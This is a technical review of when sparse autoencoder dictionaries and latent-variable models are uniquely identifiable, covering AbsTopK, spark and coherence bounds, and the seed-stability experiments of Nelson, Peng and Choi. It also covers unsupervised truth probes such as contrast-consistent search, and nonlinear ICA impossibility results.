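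A single AbsTopK atom can represent both ends of a concept. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "man" and "woman", Zhu and colleagues found an atom with positive coefficients for "man" and negative ones for "woman". But allowing negative coefficients brings back sign indeterminacy. Flipping the signs of an atom and its encoder weights flips the sign of its coefficient and leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so another training run could produce positive coefficients for "woman" instead.

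Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU, which keeps only values above a threshold, on two layers of each of four language models. They report that AbsTopK did better across all the tasks, but their detailed results for six tasks are more mixed. AbsTopK alone came first in 40 of 48 comparisons, including every comparison on two tasks that involve removing a concept. In one of these tasks, a classifier learns to identify professions from biased data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Researchers then remove the gender-related atoms and measure how much the classifier improves. AbsTopK should have an advantage here if removing one atom removes both ends of the concept.

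Nelson and colleagues got the opposite result on Pythia 160M, as the table shows. Lower is better for the reconstruction error in the first row, and higher is better for the two removal tasks.

| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.381 | 0.330 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.043 | 0.031 |

AbsTopK also reconstructed an image model's activations less well, although its dictionaries were more consistent between seeds for both models. Nelson's group suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict with earlier results. Another possible reason is that many real concepts have no opposite. In artificial data whose true coefficients included both positive and negative values, AbsTopK reduced the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318.

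A negative coefficient is hard to interpret when a concept has no natural opposite. "Woman" is a reasonable opposite for "man", but the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious opposite. The training objective doesn't require an atom's positive and negative directions to be related in meaning, so an AbsTopK SAE could use one atom for two unrelated concepts if they rarely occur together and their directions are roughly opposite.

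Zhu and colleagues write that the negative side can represent a concept's negation or its semantic opposite, which are different things. In a TopK code, a coefficient of zero means that the concept is absent. If an activation contains two units of a direction for French, subtracting two units removes it. Subtracting four leaves minus two units, which may not correspond to anything the network normally computes. Researchers who suppress a concept by setting its coefficient to a negative value therefore do more than remove it. The man and woman sentences show that an AbsTopK atom can represent true opposites, but not how often this happens.

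### Directions from paired examples

Researchers often look for a direction by comparing activations on pairs of examples, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. One method takes the first principal component of the differences between the paired activations, but the sign of that component is arbitrary.

The order within each pair also matters, because PCA normally subtracts the average first. If every difference is close to (2, 0), subtracting the average leaves only noise. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that multiplies each difference by 1 or −1 at random. About half of the differences then lie near (2, 0) and half near (−2, 0), so their average is close to zero and PCA finds the first coordinate. But the random signs remove any indication of which end of that coordinate is which.

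*Representation Engineering* (2023) by default finds the direction without labels, then uses labels to set its sign. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, still includes this method. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, projects the positive and negative examples onto the principal component and reverses the component if the positive examples have the lower average. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) does something similar with 4,000 pairs for fast and slow reasoning. It takes the difference within each pair, reverses half of the differences, and applies PCA. It then reverses the resulting component if the differences from slow to fast thinking have a negative average score on it.

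The sign has only two possible values, so setting it takes few labels. If each labelled pair independently indicates the correct sign 80 percent of the time, a majority vote of 25 pairs is correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. The labels determine the sign, so swapping them reverses the direction.

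### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, researchers tried to find a direction for truth without using labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, CCS gives a language model the question followed by "Yes" and the question followed by "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the two words themselves no longer separate the groups. It then trains a linear classifier to turn each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising the average of

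(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises the uninformative solution in which both are 0.5.

The CCS loss is 0.01 whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so CCS can separate true answers from false ones without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each set of predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels only to choose the sign. Scored this way, random guesses on 400 questions would average only about 52 percent. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a classifier trained with labels. PCA on the paired differences reached 70.1 percent.

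Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the true end without labels. If half of a set of unrelated statements are true, only about a quarter of the pairs joined this way will be, so the true end should become rarer. Like skewness, this method uses an asymmetry between the two ends.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later found a more basic problem than the sign. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a perfect CCS loss. For example, a classifier could make both terms of the loss zero by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and doing the reverse for the others. The proof doesn't show that a linear classifier can compute every such property or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

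In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the language model Chinchilla 70B, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 percent for CCS, PCA and a clustering method. PCA, clustering and many CCS runs instead separated the prompts by the added word. In another experiment, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's. They note that the methods might only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer.

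*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is the wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Labels can show when this assumption fails. With the added words, accuracy on the reviews was about 50 percent, so reversing the sign would not have helped.

But labels from too narrow a set of questions can make a wrong direction look right. In a third experiment, Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set the sign using only texts on other subjects, where a classifier that predicts Alice's answers is also correct. Accuracy on those texts was high, but on texts about companies almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answers.

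## When is a sparse dictionary unique, and do trained ones qualify?

More data can remove the freedom to rotate a sparse dictionary, which it never does for a Gaussian factor model. Under certain conditions, only one dictionary can reconstruct a set of activations from sufficiently sparse codes. Researchers in signal processing proved results of this kind long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Some of their theorems concern whether each activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, and others concern whether the activations determine the dictionary itself.

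### One dictionary, several codes

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in a plane: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.707, 0.707). The activation (2, 1) equals 2a₁ + a₂ and also a₁ + 1.414a₃. Both codes use two atoms, so limiting codes to two atoms doesn't rule out either one. If only one atom could be active at a time, every activation would have a single code, because no two of these atoms lie along the same line.

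The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Here it is three. Suppose that two codes c and c′ each have at most k nonzero entries and give the same activation. Then

D(c − c′) = 0

and c − c′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Unless the codes are equal, some set of at most 2k atoms must be linearly dependent. Every code with at most k active atoms is therefore unique if the spark is greater than 2k. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee, since nothing in their design keeps the spark high.

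Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are dependent. Random vectors almost never have a smaller dependent set, so their spark is 769, which guarantees that codes of up to 384 atoms are unique. An SAE with 40 active atoms needs only a spark above 80, but this guarantee assumes exact reconstruction. Two atoms a tenth of a degree apart are independent, yet a slight reconstruction error would make it impossible to tell which one was active. The spark of a trained dictionary is also hard to compute. A brute-force check that it exceeds 80 would have to examine about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

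### How distinct the atoms must be

Mutual coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine μ between any two atoms, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that m atoms of length one are dependent. The atom with the largest coefficient then equals a weighted sum of the other m − 1, with no weight above 1 in size. Taking the dot product of both sides with that atom gives 1 ≤ (m − 1)μ, so m is at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes with k active atoms are therefore unique if

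k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Among 4,096 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two is about 0.19. The right-hand side is then 3.1, so the guarantee covers codes of at most three atoms, or only two if the largest cosine reaches 0.2. Choosing the atoms more carefully could raise that limit to at most 15, because a bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974 implies that 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions always have a coherence of at least 0.033. No dictionary of this size could therefore meet the coherence condition for codes of 40 atoms.

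The coherence condition is so strict because it treats every pair of atoms as if it were the worst pair. The restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced in 2005, considers whole sets of atoms instead. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every code c with at most a given number of nonzero entries. If this holds for codes with 2k nonzero entries and δ is below 1, codes with k active atoms are unique. They are also robust to error: two codes that both reconstruct an activation to within ε can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For two atoms, δ is simply the absolute cosine between them. A cosine of 0.2 gives a limit of 2.2ε, and a cosine of 0.99 gives 20ε.

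For a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, δ is about 0.75 and the limit is 4ε, so 40 active atoms are acceptable by this standard. But the property must hold for even the worst of the 10¹⁷⁰ sets, and training may produce atoms that are much more alike than random ones.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

Suppose now that the dictionary is unknown and every activation uses exactly two atoms. The activations that use atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane. Rotating both atoms within that plane would fit these activations equally well, as in a factor model. But if other activations combine atom 1 with atom 3, they fill a second plane, which meets the first only along the line of atom 1. A rotated atom 1 would lie outside this second plane, so some activations there would need a third atom. Different combinations therefore fix a concept's direction. In the earlier example, the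 two concepts always occur together, so there is only one plane and the atoms can rotate freely within it.

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein turned this idea into a theorem in 2006. The dictionary is unique, apart from the order, scale and sign of its atoms, if its spark is greater than 2k and every combination of k atoms occurs in at least k + 1 activations that have no accidental dependencies. Squires and Ravikumar derive a version for unlimited data. In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved further bounds on how many activations are enough. Their results imply that any algorithm that reconstructs the data with sparse enough codes must have found the original dictionary.

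With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, so no data set could contain them all. Having them all is sufficient to determine the dictionary, but not necessary. Two combinations that share only one atom can be enough to isolate that atom, and Charles Garfinkle and Hillar showed in 2019 that far fewer combinations can determine a dictionary.

Even a unique dictionary may be hard to find, because training can stop at a local optimum. To address this, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, train an SAE by adjusting each unit's offset to control how often it is active. They prove that this method recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures of the features and meet certain other conditions. They also report that, on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version learned more consistent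 features than the standard methods they tested.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Most comparisons between SAEs use only their dictionaries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still give the same activation different codes. They construct a dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, where k is the maximum number of atoms active at once. With k = 2, it could contain (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1.5, 1.5) is then the sum of the first two atoms, each multiplied by 1.5, or of the last two, each multiplied by 1.118. For any encoder that uses this dictionary within the limit of k active atoms, another encoder gives equally accurate reconstructions but activates different atoms on some inputs.

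This result, which Nelson and colleagues call an impossibility theorem, shows only that some dictionaries are ambiguous. A dictionary confined to 40 of 768 dimensions would reconstruct a language model's activations badly, so training is unlikely to produce one. The alternative codes may also need negative coefficients, which an ordinary TopK SAE does not allow. For the activation (1, 0), for example, the last two atoms would need coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75.

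To get a positive result, Nelson's group weaken the restricted isometry property, requiring it only for sets of atoms formed by combining the active atoms of two codes that occur in the data. They then prove that two SAEs that meet this condition must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to a signed permutation, if their reconstruction errors are small and their codes are varied enough. To be varied enough, the codes must include, for every atom, two that share only that atom, as in the example with the two planes. The codes that use any given set of atoms must also fill a region with positive volume, rather than lie along a line or a flat sheet.

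Nelson and colleagues strengthened this last condition after they began checking the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The original condition required only one varied batch of activations for each set of atoms. The other SAE might have used different sets of atoms within that batch, leaving no single set for the proof to compare.

The limit on the reconstruction error ε is very strict:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

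Here ζ measures how varied the codes are. Even if the active atoms were perfectly orthogonal (δ = 0 and α = 1), with activations of length one and k = 40, the theorem would apply only if the error were at most about 1/(24√40), or 0.0066. The best SAE that Nelson's group trained on Pythia 160M had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of about 0.38. The theorem identifies properties that should help, but it doesn't guarantee that these trained SAEs are nearly unique.

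### A better encoder helps only on artificial data

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three ways. They used AbsTopK to allow negative coefficients. They penalized similarity between atoms that are active together and called the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. They also tried a multistep encoder, which computes a code, corrects it for interference between the active atoms, and repeats this for five steps in all.

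They first tested these changes on artificial activations made from 4,096 known atoms in 768 dimensions. In one data set the atoms were independent random directions, and in the other they formed clusters. The table compares runs with different seeds. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the atoms. The last column shows results with the SAE's encoder replaced by a standard algorithm that chooses atoms one at a time from the learned dictionary.

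| Artificial data and method | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched atoms | Code overlap | Code overlap with separate algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random atoms, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Random atoms, AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Random atoms, iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random atoms, multistep iSAE | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered atoms, TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
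| Clustered atoms, AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Clustered atoms, iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered atoms, multistep iSAE | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

TopK was at a disadvantage because the true coefficients could be negative. With random atoms, AbsTopK learned nearly the same dictionary in every run, but its codes overlapped by only 0.487. The separate algorithm reached 0.914 with the same dictionary, so the weakness was in the encoder. The multistep encoder almost eliminated that weakness. Its error was still above the theorem's limit, so codes can be nearly unique even when the theorem doesn't apply.

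The results on real activations were very different. The next table includes DINOv2, an image model, and adds a measure of interference among the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to an activation. The measure is the sum of each atom's squared cosines with the other 79, averaged over the 80 atoms. For random atoms it would be about 79/768, or 0.103.

| Model and method | Reconstruction error | Interference | Average cosine of matched atoms | Code overlap | Code overlap with separate algorithm |
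|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia 160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia 160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia 160M, multistep iSAE | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
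| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2, multistep iSAE | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

The multistep encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both models but also the least consistent dictionaries and codes. On Pythia, its overlap was 0.375, so two runs agreed on about 22 of the 40 active atoms. AbsTopK runs agreed on the most, about 31. The penalty reduced interference almost to the level of random atoms and made the separate algorithm's codes more consistent. But it lowered the overlap of the SAE's own codes on Pythia and raised it on DINOv2.

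Nelson and colleagues think most of the remaining instability comes from optimisation, though they also consider that the dictionaries may be too small. Another possibility is that real activations are not exact sparse combinations of any fixed set of atoms. A more flexible encoder could then fit the remainder differently in each run.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a fixed set of atoms exists and ask what SAEs should then find. In their theory, a model represents every text exactly as a non-negative combination of at most K of M atoms, and the dictionary satisfies the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for codes with 2K nonzero entries.

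Peng and colleagues prove that if the texts combine the atoms in enough ways, any exact dictionary with M atoms and at most K active per text must be the original one. Every exact dictionary needs at least K active atoms for some texts, and one with fewer than M atoms in total needs at least 2K. For example, if K = 1 and the activations lie along the three atoms in the plane described earlier, a dictionary with only two atoms needs both to represent the third direction. The theorem doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than M atoms, so surplus atoms could still differ between runs.

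Real SAEs probably have too few atoms and never reconstruct activations perfectly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms approximately recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. This requires a nearly optimal dictionary with the right number of active atoms, and each atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

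The guarantee is weak. If the shares are inversely proportional to the square of an atom's rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so it covers at most the 64 most common atoms in a dictionary of 4,096, even with C = 1. If the shares are inversely proportional to rank, as word frequencies roughly are, it may cover almost none. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and think a stronger theorem is possible.

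They tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts. Of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6 percent for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Matching features by the correlation of their coefficients instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent.

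They also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on different collections of texts. Between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched across any two collections, compared with at most 15 percent, and usually almost none, for principal components. PCA is an easy method to beat, because its axes are unstable when variances are nearly equal. A comparison between seeds is more informative, and Peng and colleagues provide one for three other sizes of Gemini SAE:

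| Atoms in the SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

So some of the mismatch between text collections would probably have occurred even with identical texts. The table also helps reconcile the theory with the instability other researchers found. As the dictionary grows, the share of features that reappear with another seed falls, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856. Common features were more likely to persist, which agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that frequently active atoms match best between runs.

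Other evidence fits the theory less well. On one layer of Pythia 160M, Gerasimov and colleagues found a much larger share of unstable atoms after they quadrupled the dictionary's size. The theory could explain this if the larger dictionary had more atoms than the layer has features, but nobody knows how many features the layer has. Persistent atoms also don't establish uniqueness, because activations could have many strong, recurring directions without being exact sums of a fixed set of atoms. And Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on the residual stream, which may differ from a text embedding and is where most of the instability findings come from.

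### Concepts within concepts

Hierarchies break the assumption that every atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom. A text about dogs is always about animals, for example. Let a and d be the atoms for animals and dogs, with coefficients x and y. For any number t ≥ 0,

xa + yd = (x + ty)a + y(d − ta)

Both sides use two atoms on texts about dogs and one on texts about other animals, so sparsity can't determine t. The dog atom can therefore turn away from the animal atom without losing fit, much like an axis in an oblique rotation. If the original atoms are perpendicular and of equal length, t = 2 turns the dog atom by 63 degrees. It is still active on exactly the same texts. But its cosine with the original is 0.45, so a comparison at the usual threshold of 0.7 would count it as a different feature. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for hierarchies, which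 guarantees recovery of the texts on which each feature is active, but not of its direction.

Earlier researchers had noticed that broad features often split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad feature should return once the dictionary is large enough for both. They found an example in Gemini's features for words that begin with "a". With 512 atoms, one feature was active on at least 88 percent of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the best feature for "a" was active on all the "ah" words but only 24 percent of the "ab" words, which had their own atom. With 131,072 atoms, a broad feature was again active on at least 93 percent of each group, and the narrower groups also had separate features. The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as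 the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active atoms may cause much of the splitting.

### Constraining the atoms or replacing the encoder

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, in which every atom must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights. This can remove a rotation that sparsity permits, such as the one in the earlier example of two concepts that always occur together. The atoms must lie within the region that the activations fill, but they must also enclose it to reconstruct every activation with non-negative coefficients. Only atoms along the region's edges do both. These are the same mixed features that a ReLU SAE's penalty selects, so the dictionary is unique but wrong. Fel and colleagues reported more consistent dictionaries, but the runs they compared shared a starting dictionary.

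*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder. For each activation, its method, ConSDL, searches for the non-negative code that minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty makes the coefficients too small, so ConSDL recalculates the chosen ones without it and then updates the dictionary. It also penalises atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

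In 16 artificial settings, with up to 12,288 true atoms, ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly, while other SAEs often failed when there were many atoms or some were rare. With 3,072 atoms, searching for new codes with a trained TopK dictionary raised their average correlation with the true codes from 0.862 to 0.947. The same search did not help with 9,216 atoms, where TopK had learned a poor dictionary and the correlation stayed at 0.048.

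On activations from two language models and two image models, ConSDL's matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between seeds, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. The averages for six types of SAE were about 0.71 and 0.57. ConSDL's advantage over the best of the six on each measure was smaller, at 1.9 percent for atoms and 13.3 percent for coefficients. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

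Their experiments also show that agreement between seeds can be misleading, because a dictionary that repeats a few reliable directions can be very consistent while representing few concepts. On the image model CLIP, searching for codes without the other two steps gave an average cosine of 0.84, higher than the full method's 0.78. But 9,270 of the 12,288 atoms in the resulting dictionary were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full method's dictionary.

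Even when dictionaries trained from different seeds agree, their atoms may still change with dictionary size. In a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 atoms for CLIP, one atom responded to golden retrievers. With 12,288 atoms, six atoms for details such as fur, tails and muzzles replaced it, with cosine similarities of only 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever atom at both sizes, as the recovery principle predicts for a common feature. The larger dictionaries also used about 128 active atoms instead of 32, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

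## Where does the comparison with factor models fail for nonlinear models?

Rotating the axes of a Gaussian factor model doesn't change its fit, but every change the model permits is linear, so a single matrix can undo it. In a neural network, later layers can also compensate for nonlinear changes to the features, which no matrix can undo. A network may also represent a concept as a curve rather than a direction, and then no axis is the correct one.

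### Twisting a Gaussian

Suppose that two hidden variables, z = (z₁, z₂), are independent and normal with mean zero and variance one. A nonlinear function g, called the decoder, turns them into the measured data, x = g(z). Now turn each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance r from the origin:

T(z) = R(45° · r²) z

where R(θ) is the matrix that rotates by θ. The point (1, 0) turns by 45 degrees and lands on (0.707, 0.707). The point (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees and lands on (−2, 0).

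This twist leaves the distribution unchanged. The density of z depends only on r, so turning a circle around the origin doesn't alter it. The twisted variables are therefore also independent and normal with variance one. To produce the same data from them, the decoder only has to undo the twist first:

g(T⁻¹(T(z))) = g(z)

A factor model can't undo the twist, because its decoder is the matrix Λ and undoing the twist requires a nonlinear operation. A large enough neural network can undo it to any desired accuracy.

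No single rotation reverses the twist, because a matrix that takes (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707) must take (2, 0) to (1.414, 1.414), whereas the twist takes it to (−2, 0). Procrustes alignment would still return the best-fitting rotation, but the aligned variables would correlate with the originals at only 1/(1 + π²/4), or 0.29. Even the best linear map would explain only 8 percent of the variance.

Linear ICA can detect a rotation of two independent uniform variables because the rotation turns the square that their points fill. But a nonlinear map can mix the variables and leave the square intact. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a map that rotates only the points inside a chosen disc, by an angle that falls to zero at the disc's edge. The points still fill the square evenly, so the new variables are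 also uniform and independent. Repeating this with other discs gives infinitely many more solutions.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes another way to mix non-Gaussian variables while keeping them independent, which is to make each variable Gaussian, rotate, and then restore the original distributions. For example, suppose two independent variables are uniform between 0 and 1. Replacing each coordinate of the point (0.9, 0.5) with the matching value of a standard normal variable gives (1.28, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.906, 0.906), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). The new variables are also uniform and independent, but each mixes both of the old ones.

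Squires and Ravikumar prove a general rule for linear and nonlinear models. A change to the hidden variables can go undetected only if it is allowed by the assumptions about both their distribution and the decoder. Independent standard normal variables allow rotations and many nonlinear changes, such as twists. A linear decoder allows any invertible matrix, so only rotations and reflections satisfy both assumptions. If the variables are still independent with variance one but at most one is Gaussian, only signed permutations remain. (Squires and Ravikumar list only reorderings here, but changing a variable's sign also preserves its independence and variance.) An unrestricted decoder allows every one-to-one change, so only the assumptions about the distribution can rule any out.

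### Two impossibility results

Nonlinear ICA is the problem of recovering independent sources after an unknown nonlinear function has mixed them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it has no unique solution without further assumptions. One of their arguments uses a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1951. With two measured variables, it replaces x₁ by its percentile rank and x₂ by its percentile rank among cases with the same x₁. Both ranks are uniformly distributed, and the second has the same distribution at every value of x₁, so they are independent whatever the real sources were. But the first "source" is only x₁ on a new scale, and listing x₂ first would give a different answer. Anderson and Rubin's lower-triangular loadings similarly depend on the order of the tests.

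In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result about disentangled representations, in which changing one real factor, such as an object's colour, changes only one coordinate. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. So if a method finds a disentangled representation of some data, another set of hidden variables explains the same data equally well, and each of them depends on every coordinate of that representation. Because the method uses only the data, it would return the same representation if these mixed variables were the real factors, and the representation would then not be disentangled.

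Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods of the time, which were all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder gives each hidden coordinate a mean and a variance instead of a single value, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw from these distributions. Training also pushes the distributions towards independent standard normals. The researchers trained six versions at six settings on seven image datasets with 50 seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models.

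On average, the method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the better models. Settings chosen for their high score with one seed did at least as well as random settings 81 percent of the time on the same dataset and score, but only 59 percent of the time on a random dataset.

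These experiments tested the methods of 2018, and later methods score better. The theorem also applies to later methods, but only if they make no assumptions. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

### Assumptions that rule out the twist

The table lists several sets of assumptions and the ambiguity that remains under each, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit.

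| Decoder | Hidden variables | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth one-to-one function | Independent | Twists and infinitely many other changes |
| Preserves volume | Independent | Infinitely many changes |
| Preserves angles, three or more variables | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Signed permutations, shifts and one common scale |
| Continuous one-to-one ReLU network | Independent standard normal | One rotation or reflection |
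| Continuous one-to-one ReLU network | Clusters, each normal | Any invertible matrix, plus a shift |
| Any one-to-one function | Independent within each of enough known groups, with differing means and variances | Order, and a separate rescaling of each variable |

Buchholz and colleagues, who proved the results on volume and angles, compare the two cases to fluids and solids. A fluid can be stirred without changing its volume, while a rigid solid can only move as a whole. Like stirring, the 45-degree twist preserves area, but at a distance of 1 from the origin it stretches small lengths by a factor of 2.06 in one direction and shrinks them by the same factor in another. The near-isometry theorem of Nelson and colleagues excludes strong twists because it limits how much distances may change.

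The known groups in the last row come from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019). The paper assumes that the researcher observes an extra variable, such as a class label or the time of measurement, and that the hidden variables are independent within each group it defines. A twist that preserves a cloud centred on the origin would smear a cloud centred on (2, 0) into a spiral, so it can't preserve both. With two hidden variables whose means and variances both differ between groups, the paper's theorem requires at least five groups.

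Differences in group means alone cannot identify the rotation if the variables are normal with equal variances within each group, because the rotated variables are still independent and normal. Unequal variances can identify it. If the variables in one group have variances of 4 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives them a covariance of 1.5 in absolute value, so they are no longer independent.

In a simulation designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, with five sources and 40 groups, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues recovered the sources with an average correlation above 0.95, while three VAEs without the group labels failed. Khemakhem and colleagues also extended the theorem to discrete data, such as text, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

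The ReLU results need no labels. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, use the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. Undoing a twist requires a smoothly curved function, which no ReLU network can compute exactly. With standard normal hidden variables, the nonlinear model therefore has the same ambiguity as a factor model. If the hidden variables form several clusters, the ambiguity can shrink to order, scale and shift. For this, the variables must be independent within each cluster, and the ratio of variances between some two clusters must differ from one variable to the next.

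But a large ReLU network can approximate the twisted decoder as closely as desired and produce almost the same data. The theorem compares only exact fits, so with finite data it does little to rule out such a network. When Kivva and colleagues trained a clustered VAE ten times on handwritten digits, matched coordinates from different runs had an average correlation of 0.70, which rose to 0.91 after a linear alignment. The runs were therefore close to linearly related, although the theorem alone could not guarantee this.

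### Axes that VAEs choose by accident

Ordinary VAEs often find meaningful factors even though their training objective doesn't require them to. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this to the independent noise that the encoder adds to each hidden coordinate. They argue that this noise pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality, meaning that small changes in different coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions.

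A linear decoder shows why. Let its columns be d₁, …, d_q, and suppose that the measurement error has variance one. If the encoder adds noise of variance sⱼ² to coordinate j, that noise contributes

½ sⱼ²(1 + ‖dⱼ‖²) − log sⱼ

to the training loss. The best choice is sⱼ² = 1/(1 + ‖dⱼ‖²), which leaves a total of

½ Σⱼ log(1 + ‖dⱼ‖²)

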